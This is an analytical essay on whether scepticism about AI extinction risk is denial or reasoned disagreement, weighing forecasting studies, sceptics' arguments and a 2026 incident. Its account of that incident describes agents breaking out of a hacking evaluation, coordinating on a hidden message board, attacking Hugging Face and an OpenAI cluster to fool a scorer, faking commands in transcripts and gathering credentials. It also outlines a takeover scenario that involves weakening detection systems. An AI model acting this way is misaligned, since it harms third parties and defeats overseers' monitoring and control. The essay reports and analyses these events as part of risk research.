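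A study from April and May 2023 shows how sceptics answer the question about evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating with 11 people who were worried. Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

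The sceptics could say what would change their minds, even though their position looks stubborn. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't persuade them, but they would worry more if independent evaluators found that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. In one of the institute's illustrations, a sceptic who starts at 1% picks an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average out at the original 1%. Someone whose estimate would stay the same whatever happened fails the test for reasoned disagreement.

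Sceptics who keep their overall view have not necessarily failed the test. Scientists who run joint studies with their rivals don't often convert either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted. It matters more whether people take seriously the evidence they said would change their minds once it turns up. The break-outs of 2026 are not quite what the sceptics of 2023 had specified, but they are close enough that those sceptics should have become somewhat more worried.

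Many replies to the warnings answer a different claim. Saying that AI will never be conscious, or will never hate us, does not answer a warning that assumes neither. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse nearly 2,000 conclusions that guests had argued for on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. One guest, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent sceptic of the warnings, told Fridman that an AI trying to manipulate people would run into their personal AI assistants, which would block it like a spam filter. He also expected breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He may be wrong, but he is answering the claim that humans could not contain a hostile system.

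Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The same was broadly true of the other guests who discussed extinction. Guests may not give the reasons that convinced them, and a podcast with interviews this long presumably attracts people who have arguments. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most prominent sceptics are in denial.

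People often apply double standards to trends. One of the AI experts whom Field surveyed complained that a warning about fast progress was a naive extrapolation from a graph. That is a fair complaint, but anyone who makes it should also give up the popular reassurance that humanity has coped with every new technology so far, because that is an extrapolation too. Similarly, 35% of Field's respondents believed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Anyone who won't believe in loss of control without a demonstration should also want one before believing this.

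### Hard cases

Wood's essay on dw2 gives dismissing the warnings because some very smart people say there is no danger as an example of denial. But this can be reasonable, because everyone has to rely on experts about most things. Someone is in denial if fear makes him ignore the many very smart people who say there is a danger. That is true even if he turns out to be right because superintelligence is impossible, just as a smoker who refuses to read about cancer is in denial even if he lives to 95.

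In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the usual data on AI progress fit an S-shaped curve, and that the steepest part had already passed. AI has kept improving quickly since then, which counts against their curve. But their disagreement was reasoned, even if it was mistaken, because they fitted a rival model to named data and said that they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one of their own.

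Believers can fail the tests as well. Some might treat bad behaviour by an AI in a test as proof of danger, and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Good behaviour may well be weak evidence, since models can detect when they are being tested. But if bad behaviour would raise a person's estimate of the danger, good behaviour has to lower it at least slightly. A believer who refuses to accept this is shielding a belief from evidence, just as a denier does. The worried group in the 2023 study did better, agreeing that it would be reassured if evaluators had still found no such dangerous abilities by 2030.

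The day after the Anthropic employees' warnings, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". This claim is harder to classify. He offered it as a summary of a longer essay, and its bluntness doesn't show whether it is denial or reasoned disagreement. To find out, one would have to ask him what a company would need to build before he withdrew it.

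### Cohen's three forms

Cohen also sorts denials by what the person denies. In *literal* denial, the person denies the fact itself. An example is the claim that nobody who builds AI really thinks it could kill everyone, which Hubinger and Marks have publicly contradicted.

In *interpretive* denial, people accept the fact but give it a milder meaning, as when officials call torture "moderate physical pressure". Someone who accepts that AI models broke out of their testing environments might call the episode an ordinary software bug. That description could be right, but the person is in denial if they chose it because it was soothing, without looking at what the models did.

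Cohen calls the last form *implicatory* denial. People accept the fact and its usual meaning but deny what follows from them. For example, a passenger on the underground sees a mugging, understands what is happening and decides that it is someone else's problem.

This form fits people who accept the risk from AI and carry on as before, such as the quarter of American voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely but didn't rank AI among their top issues. PauseAI, a group that wants to pause AI development, says in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that most people who learn about extinction risks go on with their days as if they had learned nothing. These people don't dispute the evidence, so asking about it won't identify them. Asking how they treat other dangers is more useful. Someone who insures a house against a fire that will probably never happen, but is unconcerned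 about an extinction they call likely, has to explain why they treat the two risks differently.

Inaction may have an innocent explanation. Cohen accepts that doing nothing can be perfectly justified when nothing a person could do would help. He is harder on people who know what they should do and could do it without risk. A voter may reasonably doubt that she has any influence over OpenAI. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people about the risks of AI and found that they often felt powerless and saw its rise as inevitable. The study had no control group, and its scenario was a massive cyberattack, not extinction, so it can only suggest what to look for. But resignation could explain much of what looks like indifference.

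### Two arguments from dread

In a paper on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an objection he called "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking "would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing thought that people seldom said this so openly but that it affected most who considered the subject. He wrote that humans like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation and in no danger of losing their commanding position. He expected this feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking most. He thought the objection didn't need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

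The joke has a point, because the objection goes from "this would be terrible" to "this is false" without any facts about machines. Turing added that people who believe it "would probably not be interested in any criteria" for settling the question, which is close to saying that no evidence would change their minds. He was writing about machine thought, not extinction, and his remark about intellectuals was a guess. Dread can also be a good reason not to build something, but it is a bad reason to believe that nobody can build it.

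The argument that Wood heard from people who dislike the remedy is a more political version. He sets it out in four steps:

1. Any solution to the risk from AGI will involve pervasive monitoring and widespread restrictions.
2. Only an autocratic world government could impose them.
3. Any autocratic world government would be absolutely terrible.
4. Therefore the risk can't be that bad.

Wood asks readers to find the mistake in this argument. The conclusion doesn't follow, because it is about the danger and the first three steps are about the remedy. In the same way, a tumour is just as dangerous even if the operation to remove it would be horrible. The argument would also have to assume that every serious danger has a tolerable remedy, and there is no reason to believe that.

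The second step is doubtful too. Wood hopes for "middle ways" that would include global monitoring and auditing of AI without autocracy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites around the world without governing any country. How much monitoring the first step requires depends on the technology. Governments could watch only a few companies if those were the only ones with data centres large enough to build dangerous AI, but they would have to monitor far more widely if people could one day build it cheaply at home.

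Someone might put the chance of extinction at 1% and prefer to live with that risk rather than accept near-certain tyranny. This argument resembles denial but is respectable, because it is a judgement about policy and does not change the estimate of the risk.

Disliking a remedy can affect what people believe about a danger. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found in 2014 that American Republicans were more willing to accept climate science when the proposed solution relied on the free market rather than on regulation. The closest evidence for AI is a correlation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimated that people who thought current rules weren't strict enough had a 59.8% chance of being strongly concerned that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for people who found the rules appropriate. The simpler explanation seems to be that fear of AI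 makes people want stricter rules, but a dislike of regulation might also be suppressing fear in the second group.

### Proposed psychological causes

Wood develops his suspicion about terror in Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, drawing on Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death*. Becker argued that people build religions, philosophies and art partly to numb their dread of dying. Wood extends the idea to the species, suggesting that people who can't bear the thought of humanity dying out, or ceasing to matter, will favour any argument that AI is overhyped, is much like earlier technologies, or can be unplugged. This is plausible, but Wood doesn't test it on beliefs about AI. Fear could also have the opposite effect, since frightened people sometimes exaggerate a danger.

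*Normalcy bias* is the tendency to expect life to go on as usual even in an emergency. PauseAI thinks people are reacting to AI this way, but its evidence comes from other disasters, in which it says about 80% of people show signs of the bias. Survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and around 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks.

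Those people were already in the middle of a disaster, whereas an extinction warning is a prediction. Every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and expecting tomorrow to resemble today is usually sensible. Neither the sceptics nor the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study started from an obvious bias. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

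Another common explanation is that people have a poor feel for exponential growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a trend in which AI capabilities double every seven months. At that rate, they would grow a little more than threefold in one year and about 380-fold in five. Someone who expected every year to add the same amount as the first would predict only about 12-fold growth over the five years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes the same point, drawing on the physicist Albert Bartlett and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Both works apply a general claim about human thinking to AI by analogy.

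There is direct evidence that people underestimate AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked skilled forecasters to predict AI scores on two difficult tests. Progress exceeded their predictions, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023. AI experts guessed even lower than the forecasters. But low guesses about test scores can have causes other than misunderstanding exponentials, and they don't show what people believe about extinction.

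Bengio has come close to admitting that career interest helped delay his worry about AI. In an interview quoted by PauseAI, he tried to explain the delay by saying it was very hard for the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might be dangerous, and added, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it."

Field's survey loosely supports the idea that career interest shapes views of AI risk. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. But only about 18 respondents worked in industry and 10 in safety, and people who already fear AI presumably choose safety work. Safety researchers also have careers to protect. Marks reports that senior employees at Anthropic tend to be more worried, which is not what one would expect from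 career interest.

Field thinks many sceptics doubt the warnings because they haven't come across the arguments. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If Field is right, some apparent denial is only a lack of information. But Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading may be too little, or people may learn terms like "scalable oversight" because they are already worried.

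### Scepticism as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether organisations might spread doubt about superintelligence on purpose. He calls scepticism *politicised* when people voice it in public for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main model is the tobacco industry. When evidence linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s, the industry began promoting the idea that the science was unresolved and that governments therefore shouldn't regulate. This strategy only requires keeping the argument going, and other industries later used it on acid rain and climate change.

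Baum thought superintelligence would suit this strategy unusually well because large companies might make a lot of money from it and nobody can safely build one to test whether it is dangerous. Many of the experts best placed to judge the danger would also be building the technology, whereas the scientists who studied smoking and cancer were not the ones growing tobacco. Companies could also use the sincere scepticism of researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after inflated promises. In 2018 he saw hints of politicised doubt but no advertising campaigns or other large spending.

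AI developers' behavior since then doesn't look much like the tobacco industry's. The heads of the three best-known developers signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Amodei and Altman have since called for slower development. Coxon's claim that executives are franker in private does resemble what happened at ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed climate change while its publicity cast doubt on it. But Hubinger and Marks spoke out while still employed. Baum had also allowed that companies might profess concern in order to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise that they care about nature.

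In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Its public case was mainly about jobs and American leadership in technology. Such a campaign can succeed without mentioning extinction, so it supports Baum's expectation that companies would resist regulation, but not the expectation that they would do so by manufacturing doubt. A less visible campaign to manufacture doubt may still exist. The public learned the extent of the tobacco industry's efforts only decades later, when lawsuits forced companies to release their files.

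### The objection to the word "denial"

Sceptics can reply that calling someone a denier assumes the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. Cohen calls a similar difficulty the "denial paradox". To call the statement "I didn't know" a denial, one has to assume that the speaker did know. Overwhelming evidence justifies using the word for people who dispute that the Holocaust happened or that smoking causes cancer. There is no such evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

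Defining denial by its cause answers part of the objection, since a person can be in denial about a danger that turns out not to exist. But the word still implies that the danger is real, and using it encourages people to explain why their opponents hold a view instead of answering their arguments. PauseAI says that people dismiss the warnings as hype or a cult mainly because those explanations are comforting. Sceptics offer similar explanations for belief in the warnings. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan traces the idea to "particular corridors of power" and not to scientific consensus, while Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says the idea is familiar because of science fiction. Any of them might be right about where a belief came from, but that would not settle whether AI is dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential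 Risk* (2025) more usefully sets out the sceptics' arguments and judges them on their merits.

Labels also make people less honest. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes the opposite pressure in policy discussions, where people apologise for sounding like sceptics before raising a doubt.

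Even the word "sceptic" can be misleading. One member of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical group objected that they were also concerned about the risk, but thought it much less likely. Another wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and a third that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

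## Arguments that the warnings are mistaken

Sceptics need to refute only one step of the argument behind the warnings. Some say that AI will never be capable enough to end humanity, or that it would have no motive to. Others say that it could not kill everyone even if it tried, or that humans would stop it first.

### AI will not become capable enough

1. AI could end humanity only if it became far more capable than people.
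2. Today's methods will not produce AI like that, and nobody has explained what would.
3. So there is no good reason to expect AI that could end humanity.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport compares talk of superintelligence to a scientist lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would ask why anyone expects to clone a dinosaur, and would not be satisfied to hear that genetics is progressing quickly. A speaker at the World Science Festival doubted today's methods in particular, arguing that making models bigger had not produced AGI and that most recent progress had come from the "harness", the ordinary software around a model, such as loops and tools for running code.

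That may be a good criticism of the theory that size is all a model needs. It matters less for safety, because the danger comes from the whole system. If a model with a code interpreter can break into a company's servers, the harm is the same whichever part made it possible. Newport's comparison has also become less convincing, because nobody has cloned even a small dinosaur, whereas AI developers keep producing more capable systems. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, sceptics used to say AI would "magically" need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and companies then got the billions by ordinary means.

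The best-documented example of what AI could do by the second half of 2026 is the OpenAI break-out. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can exploit flaws in software. The agents got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

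The agents found flaws that Hugging Face didn't know it had, and divided the work among themselves. Cotra notes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that only six months earlier, a typical publicly documented case of an AI cheating involved a single agent tampering with the tests it had to pass. A sceptic would struggle to argue that progress had stalled. OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon be as capable.

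Sceptics can reply that hacking is one skill among many, and that these agents were plainly not superintelligent. Most had the right answers to their tasks within days, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. The scorer didn't check, so continuing the attacks did not improve their scores. The agents also got in each other's way. The investigators needed other AI agents to help read the enormous transcripts, and described those helpers as "often-unreliable".

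This reply is sound, but it is mostly about when superintelligence might arrive. To rule out superintelligence for good, a sceptic would need a reason why no future method could work, which is a much stronger claim than that today's methods can't. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually.

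### Capable AI would have no motive to harm us

1. AI would threaten humanity only if it wanted something that conflicted with human survival.
2. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and doesn't bring any wants with it.
3. A system clever enough to be dangerous would also understand human values and respect them.
4. So a superintelligent system would not threaten humanity.

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares tend to focus on the second premise. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of hiding their conclusion in their definition of intelligence, and Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that they never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. Melanie Mitchell has defended something like the third premise. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, she said she didn't believe that a superintelligent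 system would fail to care about our values, such as that killing all humans is wrong.

In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, who earned one of the first PhDs in AI, calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise people are exploiting them and rise up. He may well be right, but the warnings don't assume that any of this will happen.

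Mitchell's argument is better, but Mitchell infers too quickly that a system that understands human values will care about them. Confidence tricksters often understand their victims' values very well. *Examining Popular Arguments*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and his colleagues, uses the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A superintelligent system would surely know what Midas meant. The hard part is training it to act on what he meant rather than on whatever its training happened to reward.

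Intelligence alone may not produce wants, but companies also train agents to finish tasks and reward them for doing so. This can produce something that works like a want, whether or not the agent feels anything. Bostrom's argument about resources and shutdown then applies, and Swoboda and colleagues add that becoming more capable would also help with almost any task. A sceptic can answer that training determines how strongly a system pursues such goals. An agent trained to settle for a decent attempt, or to stop when told, would have little use for unlimited resources.

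The Hugging Face agents are a useful test case because nobody gave them a hostile goal. Wijk and colleagues found that most of them attacked to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI published the reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on because it wanted a solution. Wanting to pass a test was enough to cause an attack on another company that would have been a serious crime if a person had done it. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This looks like a small version of the resource-gathering Bostrom predicted.

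Some of the evidence also supports sceptics. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the full investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A few weeks before the attack, METR concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents routinely deceived or overstepped when tasks were hard. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

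OpenAI could also partly explain the behaviour. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company found its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by forbidden methods. Mistakes in training are easier to fix than a desire for power that comes with intelligence itself, but OpenAI found these mistakes after the break-in.

Changing Lanes describes an experiment suggesting that models can pick up preferences nobody intended. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and mentioned that a negative grade would get the author "punished". The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When told that *positive* grades would lead to punishment, they gave them only 3% of the time. This might be a real preference or an imitation of merciful people in the training data, but either way it changed how the models graded. The result is hardly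 evidence of hostility, since sparing people from punishment is a kind motive, but it weakens the claim that a capable system has no motives except the ones its developers give it.

### Even a hostile AI could not kill everyone

Marcus thinks that even if a superintelligent AI wanted humanity gone, people who warn of extinction would still have to prove most of their case. He made this argument in an essay published on 10 September 2026, after Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years.

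1. A motive and superintelligence are not enough to wipe out humanity. There must also be a workable way for the AI to get from these to the death of every last person.
2. Nobody has described one convincingly.
3. People would fight back, and those who predict extinction underestimate them and know little about war.
4. So people need not worry that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

Marcus accepts Coxon as a credible witness to what people at the two companies believe, and agrees that the companies are guilty of hubris. He praises Yudkowsky and Soares's book for getting people to take the risk seriously. He calls it the best attempt he has seen at explaining how AI might kill everyone, but he finds the explanation weak. Lawfare's review likewise lists three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

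Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the weaker side in a contest cannot predict how it will lose. Someone who plays a top chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, because anyone who could predict the moves would be as good at chess as the program. In the same way, soldiers in 1800 could not have described the missiles that an army from 2000 would use to defeat them.

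This shows that the absence of a detailed plan is weak evidence of safety, but not that the AI would win. People trust the chess program to win because it has beaten strong players countless times under fixed rules, whereas no superintelligence has ever fought anyone. Some contests also give the cleverer side no advantage. For example, a careful child can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. The argument about prediction assumes that exterminating humanity is more like chess than noughts and crosses. The real world does offer far more room for surprise than noughts and crosses, but a plan to kill everyone would also have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in bunkers. A plan that killed 99% of humanity would still leave about 80 million people alive.

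Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on humans for electricity, chips and data centres, and so would preserve us much as we preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people with persuasive content, and hack into whatever it needed. These abilities would give it power over people but would not end its need for them. If human workers still ran the power stations, killing them would cut off the AI's own electricity. It would have to wait until machines could do the work, so its dependence on people might delay extinction but does not make it impossible.

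A more important limit of Marcus's argument is that it addresses only annihilation, while extinction warnings can also be about humans permanently losing control. Cotra sketches how that might happen without a war. In this scenario, AI agents first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers. They then bring newer, more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents gain control of the company and the models it develops next. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models.

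Cotra, one of the three investigators, felt the Hugging Face attack was "more than 50% of the way" from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a takeover of this kind. This was her impression of how far AI behaviour had moved, not a probability. She thought agents would probably be able to set up the hidden operation within another six months, and called the later steps plausible. Each of those steps could fail, but the mechanism she describes uses no unknown technology and doesn't depend on defeating humanity in battle. Someone persuaded by Marcus should lower their estimate of extinction a lot and their estimate of permanent loss of control only a little.

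### Humans will notice trouble and intervene in time

In 2016, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, about an AI that might cause human extinction. He replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building an all-powerful, malevolent, tamperproof computer in the first place. Swoboda and colleagues set out a longer version of this argument, which this list adapts.

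1. AI could not threaten humanity without first passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off.
2. People would recognise the danger at one of these checkpoints.
3. They would then be willing and able to stop it.
4. So AI will not end humanity.

Swoboda and colleagues have little hope for the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system could copy itself to other computers, or make itself so essential to power grids and banks that turning it off would be a disaster in itself. They think the decision whether to build it is more promising, but it requires developers to recognise a dangerous system beforehand and to agree not to build it. They point out that no frontier developer joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life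 Institute requested in 2023. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the institute.)

The case against the late checkpoints assumes full superintelligence. A system that is very capable but not superintelligent might make mistakes and give people time to react. How well people react is partly an empirical question, and the Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
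|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to a shared software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | Crashed the service by overloading it | The security team blocked a known weakness and later rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board |
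| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed its evaluations |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs |

People did notice signs several times, but they didn't understand what they meant. The staff who saw the first message board in May were not the people who led the response in July, and those leaders did not know how significant it was. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The second premise is therefore much less certain than Schmidt's question makes it sound, because people can notice something odd without recognising the danger.

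The third premise held up better in July. Once OpenAI understood what was going on, it stopped the runs, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed other training. But this wasn't a hard test, because the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and put little effort into hiding from people. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they saw were small and most were easy to spot. But humans read those transcripts too, and an agent trying to deceive them could use the same trick.

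The investigation also has gaps. Nearly all its transcripts date from 7 to 13 July, before the worst of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A small part of the activity was missing from the data, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The most relevant gap is that they didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it doesn't show whether a more careful company would have caught them.

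*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) reports Mitchell's view that OpenAI's agents were never out of control. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention". OpenAI confirms that it was running the models with weaker safeguards than those in its public products. However, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. METR's June report supports both sides. It found that the most advanced models still did their hard thinking in ordinary language, which monitors could read, and that real monitoring systems had caught a lot of bad behaviour.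 But the quality of these systems varied, and agents could disable or fool some of them.

Philip Ball, a science writer, uses Mitchell's point to argue that stories about AI "going rogue" shift responsibility away from the company. He is right that OpenAI was responsible, but that is a reason to worry more about AI. If the operators weren't paying attention during a test of hacking ability, it is hard to rely on operators in general to pay attention when it matters most.

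Sceptics sometimes argue that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation, so society should fix those and needn't spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty and raise several objections. If "failing" covers every decision that leads to harm, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If it means something narrower, a catastrophe might still arise from the work of many separate researchers who each acted reasonably. People would also have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter. Even then, they may not be able to overcome their failings well enough, because they might get only one attempt with a superintelligence.

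### Doubting the date and doubting the danger

The title of Marcus's essay says that AI will not kill all humans *by 2030*. This is a much weaker claim than saying that extinction is not a serious risk, but people on both sides often treat an argument about one claim as if it settled the other.

Marcus has fairly consistently distinguished the risk of extinction from AI's other dangers. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause but not the statement about extinction two months later (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). His advice about Yudkowsky and Soares's book was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." (Marcus, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*). Less than a month after telling readers not to worry about 2030, he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that companies could not regulate themselves (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology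 could lead to deaths*, 2026).

Gary Marcus is easy to misread. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as disagreeing with Coxon about timing but finding his account "plausible". Marshall took this to mean that Coxon was too alarmist about the date but that his warning was not implausible. But Marcus was referring to Coxon's description of how people at the two companies think.

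Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of AI causing extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20%, according to the writer Andrew Doyle. If the risk is the same every year, that comes to about 1.4 to 2.9% over the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. If the risk grows as AI improves, the figure for 2030 should be lower still. So Hinton, one of the most prominent people to give these warnings, could agree with Marcus's title without changing his estimate.

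Ball would object to the whole calculation. In the essay that reports Mitchell's view, he says that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade seems "plucked out of thin air". Hinton's numbers are some evidence for this. His estimate of 10 to 20% over thirty years implies only about 3.5 to 7% over ten if the risk is constant, yet he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". He may have become more worried, may think the next decade is unusually dangerous, or may not mean any of these numbers very precisely.

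Ball's main objection, in the Prospect article *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, is that the public debate too readily assumes that the people who make a technology know best what it will do to the world. Marcus says much the same about the AI companies' staff. This fair criticism applies more to some steps in the argument than to others. Hubinger is well placed to judge whether anyone knows how to align a superintelligence, but whether such a system could kill everyone depends on biology, war and the economy, where he has no special authority.

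But doubting an expert's estimate of, say, 10% does not justify an estimate of 0.1%, and the title of Ball's essay in Prospect sounds more confident than such doubt allows. He could reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the extraordinary claim. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to believe that AI will kill everyone, but less reasonable for deciding whether to take precautions, since people often take them against dangers they think unlikely.

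If humanity is still here in January 2031, someone who had put the chance of extinction by then at 2% will have learned very little about the chance of extinction by 2040, because they already expected survival. Many people will nevertheless say that the warnings were wrong.

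## Trust in AI, its developers and existing institutions

Someone can accept an alarming estimate of the danger and still be content to go ahead. In Wood's example on dw2, two people face a one-in-ten danger, and one feels lucky while the other wants to change the odds. Wood made up that figure, but Hubinger's estimate is now close to it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports Hubinger's estimate but still worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

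### Accepting a one-in-ten risk

Wood's two people may see different stakes. A woman with a fatal disease might take a treatment that has a one-in-ten chance of killing her. But if the risk is human extinction, her grandchildren and everyone else's face the same odds, and some people would also count all those who would never be born.

A patient accepts a risky treatment when refusing it would be worse. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on the alternatives. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. In a world of about 8 billion people, that would save 400 million lives on average. Roughly 600 million people die of all causes in ten years, so AI would have to prevent two thirds of those deaths, starting immediately, to save as many lives as the delay would. But if the delay let a less careful developer take the lead and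 the risk rose to 12%, waiting would increase expected deaths from extinction as well as from the causes AI could have prevented. People who seem to differ in temperament may actually disagree about whether waiting would make AI safer, and evidence can help resolve that disagreement.

A doctor also needs the patient's consent before treatment. Nobody has asked most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill whether they accept the risk, so Coxon's objection that no private company should take this gamble would hold even if the odds were better. People don't usually get to vote on new technologies, but someone who distrusts aeroplanes can avoid flying, whereas nobody could opt out of extinction. An elected legislature could accept or refuse the risk on people's behalf, but neither an AI system nor its developer has the right to do so.

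### Trust in AI itself

Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* in October 2025. He once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute, where the two disagreed on friendly terms. He accepts that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares jump from that uncertainty to near-certain doom.

Goertzel agrees that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but he argues that nobody will build one that way. He says developers will start with some version of human values and give the system the purpose of serving at least some humans. He calls these systems our "mind children" and thinks the important work is to raise them well.

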